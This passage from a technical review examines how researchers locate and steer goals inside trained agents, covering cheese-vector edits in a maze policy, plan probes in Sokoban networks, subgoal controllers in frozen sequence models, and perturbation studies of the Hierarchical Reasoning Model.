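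To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the normalized path probability,

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct action at each of the t steps on the shortest path to the target. P is a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes the edit to channel 55 gave an average of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised this to 0.695.

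These scores are less impressive than they may look. If the mouse took each step of a ten-step path with probability 0.647, it would complete the path without a wrong or wasted move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, the figure would be 2.6%. But the mouse might still arrive after a detour, and the averages combine easy targets with very hard ones.

The hard squares are mostly those far from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. Over 100 mazes, retargeting succeeded less often as the target's distance from this path grew. At every distance, the edit still made the mouse more likely to reach the target. But without the edit the mouse rarely goes to squares far from the path, so even a large relative increase in that small probability can leave it going somewhere else.

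Mini and colleagues also placed real cheese on each target square without editing the network. This moved the mouse's target more effectively than any of their edits, which they take as evidence that other circuits outside the 11 channels also track cheese. That is plausible, but the edits may also imitate cheese poorly. The channel doesn't produce a single spike of +5.5 when it processes an image, and a more natural pattern in the same channels might have reduced the difference.

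It is also fairest to compare the edits with real cheese. The mouse often ignores real cheese far from the corner, so an edit that perfectly imitated cheese would fail there too. Part of the edits' weaker effect at greater distances therefore comes from the agent's preferences and isn't evidence against the claim that these channels carry the cheese's position.

Removing the cheese made the test easier in one respect, because the false target had no real cheese to compete with. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, has a similar limit. The experimenters replaced the instruction with filler words, and by editing one layer they made four such policies choose the intended task again. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

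A single edit does not always work in a larger network either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a goal on a grid. The patches came from runs in which the experimenters had moved the agent or the goal to make a different action correct. Patching any one of three representative layers never changed the model's action in 456 runs, while patching every layer at once always changed it. In 144 control runs where the patch should have made no difference, the action stayed the same, so patching alone did not disrupt the model. The position may be available in so many places that no single layer matters, but a patch to every layer replaces so much of the computation that its success is weak evidence about where the network represents the goal.

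### Subtracting the cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also tried to remove cheese-seeking altogether. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at its starting square, and recorded the activations at the layer that contains the 11 channels. The difference is the "cheese vector":

v = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

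They then subtracted v from the activations at every step of a run. At the starting square, this exactly restores the activations of the maze without cheese, so it must work there. At other squares the mouse's position has changed, so the same effect is not guaranteed. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction still greatly reduced the probability that, at the fork, the mouse would take the action that leads to the cheese. The mouse usually went towards the top right instead.

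The group's post describes two controls. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work merely by disturbing the layer. A cheese vector taken from a maze with the cheese elsewhere usually did nothing. This is the more demanding test because that vector is also a real difference between two runs of the network. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place in both.

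This suggests that subtraction mostly hides the cheese from the later layers. In some mazes the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the cheese was removed from the image, although in a few it did not. The same effect could also explain why adding the vector did not change cheese-seeking. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal in the same place may add nothing.

The experiment is also limited in what it can show about goals. Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of a goal representation, but all their interventions on the channels could equally have changed where the network places the cheese, or whether it detects any. Either change could stop the mouse from seeking the cheese without changing its goal, just as covering a piece of cheese can stop a person from walking to it without changing how much they like cheese. To isolate the goal itself, an experimenter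 would have to make the mouse stop seeking cheese while the rest of the network could still use the cheese's position, for example to avoid it.

### Two sub-policies or one policy

The tendency to go to the corner was much harder to isolate. Mini and colleagues found no set of corner channels comparable to the 11 for cheese. They constructed a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that the mouse could reach a point higher in the corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

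The result is at most a single dissociation. Hiding the cheese removes most cheese-seeking, but the mouse can still find its way to the corner. The reverse test would require a perturbation that removes corner-seeking and leaves cheese-seeking intact, and the top-right vector did not do this. The measurements at the fork can't replace that test, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. When the mouse becomes less likely to turn towards the cheese, some other action must become more likely, even if the perturbation never touched the part of the network that favours the corner.

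The network may have no separate part that pursues the corner. In every training maze the reward was up and to the right of the start, so training may have given the later layers a general bias toward moving in that direction, spread over many weights. Such a bias wouldn't need an activation that represents "the corner", and subtracting a vector wouldn't remove it.

The main evidence for two sub-policies is how the two vectors combine. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects and were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere. But a single policy that adds up evidence from two cues would behave the same way, so this result doesn't favour either account.

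Other evidence fits a single policy better. The mouse's choice varies with distance, and cheese near the corner attracts it more, so the two cues are not independent. In its post, the group rejects describing the agent as a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right region", partly because the mouse sometimes goes to neither. A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels that indicate a direction of travel. Following them leads to the cheese when it is inside the 5-by-5 corner region, but often leads to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. If the same channels can point to either target, the network has already combined the two cues by this stage, or at least passes both through a common route.

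*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides indirect support from different agents. Brown and Young trained 108 convolutional networks to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in 8-by-8 mazes, some with one goal object and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects that it had not been trained to choose between. Their model gives every object a single score and predicts that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(score A − score B), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

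A single list of scores can therefore describe most choices of such an agent, including one trained on two goals. This is evidence only about behaviour, because two separate sub-policies competing through a common switch could produce the same scores.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) intervened on a single trained network. A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent that collects several kinds of object and found no channels that specialise in one kind. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers did not separate the kinds either. Yet adding the same value everywhere in one channel was enough to redirect the agent completely. An experimenter can therefore steer an agent between goals even when no part of the network is dedicated to one goal, so being able to steer the maze mouse is not evidence that it has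 two modules.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

More recent experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban come closer to showing how such a network settles a conflict. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The experiments use networks with the DRC design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network has three recurrent convolutional layers that run three times before each move. Like the maze network, it keeps a map-like grid of activations in every channel.

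Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These readings formed connected routes, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the network's plan. They then built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. They counted an attempt as successful if the network solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. They used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length, as a control.

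| Perturbed layer | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box's route in layer 3 is more convincing evidence than the highest success rate, 98.8%, because random vectors almost never worked there. For the player's route, the random probes had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have redirected the player often. Almost any large disturbance on the short route may be enough to make the player avoid it. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 originals, so they are less varied than 200 separate levels would be.

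Such interventions were less reliable on standard difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), changing a box's planned direction changed the move accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when success with any one of the three alternative directions counted, as long as that direction didn't get the box stuck. When the experimenters stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

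They also trained probes for the next box and the next target, which are closer to a choice of goal than a single push is. The probes had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 74.2 for the box and 54.3 for the target, but intervening with these probes changed the move in only about 5% of cases. The network may never store its next target as a separate quantity that later layers use, and the target may just be where a box's planned route ends.

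The group's strongest result came from reading the channels directly instead of using probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's three layers and labelled 59 of them "path channels", in which a high activation on a square means that the player or a box will later move from it in a particular direction. They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, and let the network recompute those channels from its observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

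The 37 other channels include eight that hold the next action. Editing these made the network take a chosen alternative action in about 99% of 10,000 moves. Erasing their past values does little harm, though, because the network recomputes them at each step. The two perturbations therefore separate a stored plan from the immediate action that the network derives from it. This division between levels resembles the one between the core and policy layers in the simulated rat, except that here the designers did not assign the roles.

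When a box can take two routes, connections between the path channels for different directions also make the stronger activation suppress the weaker one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one starting downwards and the other to the right. Normally, only one route stayed active after a few steps. When they set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They found the same arrangement in four other networks they had trained independently.

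Both routes lead to the same target, so this conflict is about means, not goals. But it shows that evidence for one policy weighing two options can take the form of two signals inside the network in a common format, and a connection that selects between them. In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues found the signal for the cheese, but they did not find a matching signal for the corner or the place where the two interact.

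## Subgoal controllers inserted into a frozen sequence model

In the Sokoban networks, probes could often decode the next target, but edits based on those probes rarely changed the move. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) had more success controlling an agent's goals by training the intervention itself. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained networks to imitate agents that pursue one subgoal after another, then froze the weights and inserted small trainable controllers, each of which makes the network pursue a particular subgoal.

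### Two tasks made of subgoals

In both tasks, an agent has to visit coloured squares in a set order. The first is a 7-by-7 grid world with eight colours and four walls, where the agent moves one square at a time. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant applies torques to its eight joints to cross a 4-by-4 field with four colours and one wall. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt.

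For the ant, a subgoal is a single colour. In the grid world, it is a fixed pair of colours (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7), always in that order. The training data for each task contain 16 different sequences of three subgoals. The test sequence has four subgoals for the ant (0, 1, 2, 3) and six for the grid world (0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3). No transition between subgoals in the test sequences appears in the training data. For example, the ant's training data include moves from colour 0 to colours 2 and 3, but never to colour 1. A network that could only repeat familiar sequences would therefore fail at the first transition.

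The training data come from expert agents. In the grid world, the expert follows an exactly computed shortest path. The ant's expert was trained by reinforcement learning and completes 80% of the training tasks and 70% of the test tasks.

The base model learns to predict what the expert does and sees next. It is a transformer in the grid world and a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, for the ant. Training minimises

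L = −Σₜ [ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ) + λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ)]

where aₜ is the expert's action at step t, oₜ is the observation, and λ sets the weight of predicting observations. The data contain no rewards and no labels for the subgoals. But an expert's next action depends on which colour it is heading for, so a model that works out the subgoal from the expert's earlier moves can predict better.

### One matrix for each subgoal

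To control the base model, Kobayashi and colleagues change its residual stream between two layers. If e is the vector of 256 activations at that point, the controller replaces it according to

e ← e + Ue

where U is a 256-by-256 matrix. There is one matrix for each subgoal. The experimenters train it on expert sequences with the subgoals labelled, so that the model predicts the expert's actions better when the matching matrix is switched on. The base model's weights stay frozen.

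In the grid world, U has rank 16, so it can be written as a product AB. The matrix B computes 16 weighted sums of the activations e, and A adds back 16 directions scaled by those sums. This takes 8,192 weights instead of the 65,536 in a full matrix. For the ant, the controller is a linear map with no stated limit on its rank. Unlike a steering vector, which is the same every time, Ue depends on the current activations, so a single matrix can push the model differently depending on whether the blue square is to the left or right.

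On the test sequences, Kobayashi and colleagues switched the matrices on in the right order, using the true subgoals to time each change. They report that the base model then completed the new sequences with a high success rate and no further training, but they give the rates only in plots. The plots show averages over five random seeds for base models of several depths and controllers at several layers. In both tasks, success is highest when the controller is near the middle of the model.

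An attempt succeeds only if the agent moves well and reaches the right colours, so a high success rate means that the matrices change the goal without ruining the movement, including the ant's gait. In an effect table, this is a large effect on goal choice and at most a modest effect on movement. The study does not include the reverse perturbation, which would spoil the gait and leave the choice of colour intact.

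### Reading a subgoal and controlling it

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the expert's subgoal from each layer of the grid-world model. Probe accuracy rises from 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Accuracy is limited because an expert's first few steps are often consistent with several subgoals, and the probes become more confident as the expert gets closer to one of them.

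A probe can read the subgoal up to the last layer, although its accuracy falls near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. A controller works less well near the output than in the middle of the network, so the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the best place to change the subgoal.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. If so, a controller in the middle can change the subgoal and let the later layers compute the action. Near the output, the model has already done most of this computation for the old subgoal, so a linear controller would have to replace the action itself. The subgoal may still be readable there only because it can be inferred from the action being prepared. A probe could therefore find information that the model no longer uses, which is also a concern for a study that reads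 a policy from each layer of a language model.

This is better evidence for levels than a successful probe alone, but it doesn't locate a boundary between them. The controller's success at a given layer depends on both what the base model computes there and what a linear map can express, so a nonlinear controller might work well closer to the output.

### A network that produces controllers

The matrices in this experiment required labels showing which subgoal was active. Kobayashi and colleagues next tried to discover the subgoals without labels by attaching a second network, the metacontroller, to the frozen base model. The metacontroller reads the residual stream and produces a matrix U at every step.

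1. A recurrent encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers. During training, the encoder receives a summary of the whole sequence, including what happens later. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number and draws the code at random from that distribution.
2. A switching gate outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1, using only the present and the past.
3. The metacontroller combines the new code with the old one: zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁. If βₜ is 0, the old code stays in use, and if it is 1, the new one replaces it.
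4. A decoder turns zₜ into the matrix Uₜ, which acts on the base model as before.

The encoder needs access to future steps because a subgoal often becomes clear only later. An agent heading for red may at first take the same steps as one heading for green. But this access could also let the encoder pass the expert's coming actions to the base model one at a time. Training discourages this with a penalty, weighted by α, for codes whose distribution differs from a standard normal distribution. This limits the information each code can carry, and a good use of that limited capacity is to encode something that stays useful for many steps, such as the next colour. The penalty also means that codes drawn at random from the standard normal should produce sensible behaviour, which matters for the later reinforcement learning.

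After training, the gate stays near 0 most of the time and jumps close to 1 when the expert changes subgoal. The training objective doesn't directly reward rare switching. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match with the true subgoal changes essentially perfect, and the three example runs they plot for each task support this. But they don't report a score over many runs, and they checked switching patterns by hand to classify trained metacontrollers as matching the subgoals or not.

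The codes work less reliably than the timing suggests. To test them, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant move under random codes, noted which code was active when it reached a given colour, and reused that code in other layouts. Inserting a code at step 30 raised the rate at which the ant reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For the move from colour 0 to colour 1, which is absent from the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes did change the ant's target, sometimes making it turn back from another colour, but most attempts still failed. The researchers attribute part of the failure rate to the noisy way they collected the codes.

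### Reinforcement learning over controllers

The test sequences are hard for ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the base model, choosing its actions at random from its own predictions, succeeds about once in a million attempts. Their learning algorithm is related to GRPO, a standard method for training language models, and scores each attempt by

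advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

over a batch of attempts. If every attempt in the batch fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. In the million attempts of their comparison, one would expect about one success.

Their alternative, internal reinforcement learning, trains a new policy that chooses codes instead of actions. This policy replaces the encoder but, unlike the encoder, has no access to later steps in the sequence. The base model, the gate and the decoder stay frozen and form part of the new policy's environment. The policy observes the residual stream and picks a code, and the base model acts under the resulting controller until the gate triggers another choice. An attempt in the grid world then requires about six decisions instead of up to 100. If each code reliably led to one of the four subgoals, and random codes led to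 each subgoal equally often, six random codes would produce the correct sequence on average once in 4,096 attempts.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both tasks. The curves show the median of 30 runs, from ten base models with three metacontrollers each. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues divide the success rate by the expert's 70%, so a plotted value of 100% means the ant completes 70% of attempts. None of the four alternatives learned the task within a million attempts: ordinary reinforcement learning on the base model's actions, an older method called CompILE that also finds subgoals in unlabelled demonstrations, a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step, and a metacontroller trained jointly with the base model.

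The version with a new code at every step is the most informative failure, because it also begins with a high success rate. Random codes therefore help it find the reward, but it can't learn a better policy from its successes. This is likely because each attempt contains one code for every step, up to 100 in the grid world and 500 for the ant, and the reward doesn't show which codes mattered.

Kobayashi and colleagues support this with a calculation for the simplest case, in which the policy picks a single code z = μ + ε and keeps it for the whole attempt. Here μ is the policy's preferred code, ε is random noise, and r is the final reward. Learning from the code uses the estimate r·ε·∇μ to adjust the policy. Learning from the actions through the same code uses

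r · Σₜ ∇_z ln π(aₜ | sₜ, z) · ∇μ

where sₜ is the history up to step t. Each step adds noise from another random action to this sum, so its variance grows with the length of the attempt, while the variance of the first estimate does not. The sum also contains more detailed information about how the code affects each action, so learning from codes is better mainly when attempts are long and a few numbers are enough to describe the choice.

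These results have two limits. The comparison uses one test sequence for each task, and for every method, Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings, including α, that gave the best reinforcement learning results. This treats the methods equally, but the discovery of subgoals was not entirely unsupervised, because the reward on the test task helped select the metacontroller.

### What happens when the base model is not frozen

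In the jointly trained version, the same objective trains both the base model and the metacontroller. For most values of α, the gate then switches once at the start of the sequence and never again, so a single code has to serve for all the subgoals and the base model must compute whatever the code doesn't specify. The success rate of reinforcement learning with these codes stays close to zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared the frozen and jointly trained versions by varying α and plotting how much information the codes carried against how well the model predicted actions. With a frozen base model, there is a point where a little more information makes the predictions much better, and at that point the switches match the subgoals. This sharp improvement disappears in joint training. They conclude that the pretrained model already has an internal representation that fits the subgoals, and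 that freezing the model is essential for finding the subgoals.

The ant task isolates the effect of freezing better than the grid world does, because its jointly trained base model starts from the pretrained weights. In the grid world, joint training starts both networks from random weights, so the two conditions differ in both pretraining and freezing. The plotted curves for each task come from one randomly chosen base model, with ten runs for each value of α.

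### Degenerate options and the source of the benefit

This failure has a long history in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which trains agents to act on several levels. These agents often use options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in 1999. An option is a policy for a stretch of behaviour, such as walking to a door, with a rule for when to stop. A higher level can choose it as a single action. The option-critic method of 2017 learns both the options and the choice between them from reward, but Kobayashi and colleagues note that such methods often end in degenerate options. One option may take over the whole task, leaving the upper level nothing to choose, or the options may stop after every step, so that none of them covers a stretch of behaviour. The single switch in the jointly trained metacontroller is an example of the first failure.

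Designers can discourage constant switching by penalizing the agent for it, with what is called a deliberation cost. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) still uses the option-critic method with this penalty to train a controller inside a language model. The metacontroller switched rarely even without such a penalty. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) observes that designers still often supply options by hand, and that many discovery methods depend on the task's reward or on features a designer chose. Its own system, Wayfarer, is an attempt to keep the parts separate without freezing them. It trains three networks at the same time, for representation, skills and reward.

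Even when hierarchical training works better, the trained agent may not need its hierarchy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined this on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push a block. In the main hierarchical agent, an upper level set a target position every ten steps and a lower level moved towards it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks.

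Nachum and colleagues tested whether hierarchy made it easier for an agent to explore or to learn from what it had found. They trained a single-level "shadow" agent on 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. It learned from joint torques, without the upper level's targets. With rewards summed over three steps, it roughly matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and fell slightly behind on the fourth. The hierarchical agent had therefore helped mainly by collecting useful experience.

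Nachum and colleagues then built two agents that explored over longer stretches without an upper level. One alternated at random between a policy that sought reward and one that walked to random targets. The other alternated at random among five reward-seeking policies. Each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Separate networks for the policies did consistently better than one network with several outputs, so some division into parts was useful even without a hierarchy. They did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

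Kobayashi and colleagues' results partly support the view that the benefit comes from exploration. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails on their tasks because it almost never finds a reward. But the metacontroller that uses a new code at every step does find rewards and still fails, so exploration is not the whole benefit. It would help to test a shadow agent, in which the base model learns from the internal method's successful runs using ordinary actions alone. If it could learn the test sequence this way, the levels would be necessary for finding the solution but not for carrying it out. Kobayashi and colleagues do not report this test.

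### Does the controller find a sub-policy or create one?

A trained controller can add new behaviour to a network, whereas ablation can only remove behaviour that is already there. Each matrix U contains thousands of weights, which the experimenters fit to labelled examples of an expert going to one colour. U is closely related to LoRA, a method for fine-tuning models with low-rank matrices, and successful fine-tuning does not prove that a model already had the new behaviour. The metacontroller is even larger and also learns from expert sequences.

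There is good evidence that the controller doesn't create the behaviour alone. The same kind of controller works better in base models that trained for longer, and it failed completely in some models with very little training on observations. Its success also depends on the layer where it is inserted. These differences would be hard to explain if U contained the whole skill of walking to blue. But longer training may improve the base model's movement as well as its representation of subgoals, and either would make a controller more successful.

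Most plausibly, the base model already has the skills for reaching each colour, since it needs them to predict the experts, and the controller selects among them. Without a controller, the base model must make some such selection itself, based on the sequence so far. It is not known whether a separate part of the model does this. To find out, an experimenter could remove the directions that U reads and writes, leave the controller out, and check whether the ant still walks well but no longer heads for any particular colour. An experimenter could also train the same controllers in a base model that had learned to walk from experts with no colour goals. If they worked equally well there, the subgoal representation would come largely from the controllers.

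Some controllers are more restricted than a freely trained matrix, which gives them less room to create new behaviour. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning reads a language model's residual stream and, at each token, selects one feature to amplify from those a sparse autoencoder has already extracted. The system in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts how strongly it drives selected neurons while a robot policy runs. Like other forms of steering, both methods can still produce behaviour that the network would never show without intervention.

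A similar dispute concerns training. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems strengthens modes of processing that a pretrained language model already switches between, rather than creating them. According to the paper, next-token prediction does not directly encourage a model to stay in one mode, whereas a reward for the whole answer favours strategies that last for many steps. The evidence that these modes exist before reinforcement learning comes from statistical models fitted to activations, not from perturbation.

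The experimenters also built the hierarchy into the tasks. Every expert pursued one subgoal at a time, and in the grid world each pair of colours always appeared together. The division went further for the ant, whose expert received the direction of the shortest path at every cell during training and an extra reward for moving that way. One level of the process that produced the data therefore chose directions, and another moved the legs. The metacontroller recovered a structure that already existed, as perturbation did in the simulated rat. Kobayashi and colleagues ask for caution because the setting was so controlled.

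The method may work less well on messier data. The base model could learn from experts that sometimes took random steps, but the metacontroller was better at finding subgoals when its demonstrations were cleaner. It was therefore trained on optimal paths in the grid world and, for the ant, on the expert's average action instead of a randomly sampled one. Human text has no such clean version, and its subgoals may overlap or have no definite end.

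There is little independent confirmation so far. According to the PyPI page for *metacontroller*, an open-source reimplementation, a contributor replicated the interpretable division of behaviour into stretches on BabyAI, a different grid world, but the page gives no figures. It describes work on the original coloured-square environment as ongoing, so the BabyAI result supports the discovery of subgoals but not yet the success of internal reinforcement learning.

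## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a slow and a fast state

The two levels in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments came from the training data, while those in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles, are built into its architecture. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the upper level as planning and the lower level as handling details. Other researchers have since perturbed both levels, and some have trained similar networks without them, with results showing that what a part does can differ greatly from the role its name suggests.

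HRM receives a whole puzzle and outputs a completed grid. Unlike the simulated rat or the maze mouse, it does not influence what it observes next, so a perturbation can affect its answer only through computation inside the network.

### How the two states work

Wang and colleagues trained HRM to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles, find the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes, and solve ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver must infer from a few pairs of grids the rule that turns one grid into the other. They trained a separate 27-million-parameter network for each kind of puzzle, each on only about 1,000 original examples.

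The network keeps two recurrent states, z_L and z_H. Each holds 512 numbers for every cell of the grid, and each has its own four-layer transformer to update it. If x is the encoded puzzle and i counts the steps, the updates are

z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x)

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1), z_L(i)) if i is a multiple of T; otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i−1)

The fast state z_L changes at every step, while the slow state z_H changes only every T steps. In the published networks, T is 2, and one pass through the network contains four updates of z_L and two of z_H. An output layer then computes an answer from z_H. The network can repeat this pass up to 16 times, and both states carry over between passes, so it can correct its earlier answers.

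The two states differ in their connections as well as their speed. Only the update of z_L receives the puzzle directly, and only z_H feeds the output layer. These differences alone would probably lead the two states to have different contents after training, even if neither did anything like planning.

### The evidence for a planner and a worker

According to Wang and colleagues, z_L settles towards a stable value within each cycle, and the next update of z_H then gives the lower module a new problem. They describe the upper module as directing the overall strategy and the lower one as carrying out the search or refinement for each step.

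Their main quantitative evidence is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a state's activity really uses:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if the activity varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 1 if it varies in only one direction. Over 100 Sudoku puzzles, the ratio was 89.95 for z_H and 30.22 for z_L. In an untrained network with random weights, it was 40.75 for z_H and 42.09 for z_L, so the difference arises during training. Wang and colleagues compare this difference to the mouse cortex, where areas higher in the processing hierarchy also have higher participation ratios.

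The measurement shows that training makes the two states different, but not that z_H plans. As Wang and colleagues included more puzzles, the ratio for z_H grew while the ratio for z_L stayed about the same. They interpret this as flexibility. But the output layer computes the solution from z_H, and different puzzles have different solutions, so the ratio could grow in the same way if z_H merely stored the current answer. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational and leave open whether the model needs the hierarchy.

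### Perturbing the states in Sudoku

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) ran the published Sudoku network for all 16 rounds, numbered 0 to 15, and intervened on one state at a time. Without interventions, the network got 81.8% of cells right across 1,000 puzzles.

Setting z_H to zero in every round lowered accuracy by 19.3 points, and so did setting z_L to zero. Either way, the network got 62.5% of cells right, about the same as an ordinary transformer of the same size in a single pass, so it had lost nearly all the benefit of its 16 rounds. This experiment alone would suggest that the two states are equally important.

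Zeroing a state in only one round gave a very different result. Zeroing z_H in round 0 caused a drop of 6.8 points, compared with 13.0 in round 12 and 26.0 in round 15. Zeroing z_L never caused a drop of more than 1 point in the rounds tested, presumably because the network can recompute z_L from z_H and the puzzle within the same round. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the solution builds up in z_H. The larger drops in later rounds fit this conclusion, but the drops would also grow because the network has fewer rounds left to rebuild what it lost.

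Oddly, zeroing z_H only in the last round did more damage than zeroing it in every round. One possible reason is that after repeated zeroing, z_L holds more of the partial solution than it normally does, which partly compensates for the loss of z_H. If so, the 19.3 points understate what z_H contributes when the model runs normally.

Freezing z_H also lowered performance more than freezing z_L. Holding z_H at its value from near the start of the run lowered performance by 9.1 points, and holding it from round 4 onward lowered it by 2.0. Freezing z_L at any of the tested rounds had essentially no effect. This makes the 19.3-point loss from zeroing z_L harder to interpret, because a frozen z_L, like a zeroed one, can't pass anything new from one round to the next. The network may need something that z_L already contains after the first round, or the unfamiliar zeros may disrupt the network.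 Replacing z_L in every round with its average over many puzzles would help distinguish these explanations.

The clearest result comes from activation patching between puzzles. In 250 pairs of puzzles, Rodrigues and Kang replaced a state with the corresponding state from a run on a different puzzle, the donor. Replacing z_H in round 15 lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, while replacing z_L in the same round lowered it by 0.1 points. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11%, so after the z_H replacement the output kept almost nothing specific to the original puzzle. The network even overwrote some of the digits given in the puzzle.

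Patching z_H in round 4 was nearly as harmful, even though the network had 11 rounds left and still received the original puzzle at every update of z_L. The network can largely rebuild z_H if it is missing early on, but it does not recover when z_H comes from another puzzle.

| Perturbed state | Zeroed in all rounds | Zeroed in round 15 | Frozen from near the start | Donor's state in round 4 | Donor's state in round 15 |
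|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_H | 19.3 | 26.0 | 9.1 | 60.6 | 66.7 |
| z_L | 19.3 | At most 1.0 | About 0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The entries in this effect table are percentage points of cell accuracy lost. The table has one column per intervention because the task has only one scored behaviour. In every column except the first, intervening on z_H lowers accuracy far more than intervening on z_L.

Rodrigues and Kang also moved z_H between rounds of the same run. Putting a later z_H into round 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and putting the z_H of round 10 into rounds 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6. These changes are small but consistent with z_H holding a draft of the solution that improves over time.

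To explain the patching results, z_H need only hold the current answer, which the network then revises. Such a draft of the solution is not necessarily a plan. A planner might choose which part of the grid to work on next, or which digit to try, and leave the worker to fill in the grid.

### In mazes, the verdict depends on the intervention

The maze network's share of valid paths from start to goal rises from 24.7% in round 0 to 88.7% one round later, then levels off near 93%. Little is left to update after that, so freezing either state has little effect.

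Rodrigues and Kang scored valid paths because the share of correct cells reflects little of the damage. Zeroing z_H in every round lowered the share of correct cells by 0.8 points and the share of valid paths by 32.5 points. Most cells in a maze are walls or empty floor that the network only has to copy, but a single wrong cell can make a path invalid.

| Perturbed state | Zeroed in all rounds | Zeroed in round 15 | Frozen | Donor's state in round 4 | Donor's state in round 15 |
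|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_H | 32.5 | 38.5 | Small | 0.8 | 26 |
| z_L | 8.5 | At most 4.5 | Small | 43.2 | 43 to 56 |

The entries show the drop in valid paths, in percentage points. Zeroing suggests that z_H is the important state, whereas patching suggests that z_L is. Patching in a donor's z_L lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points at every tested round from round 4 onward, but patching in a donor's z_H had almost no effect until the last round.

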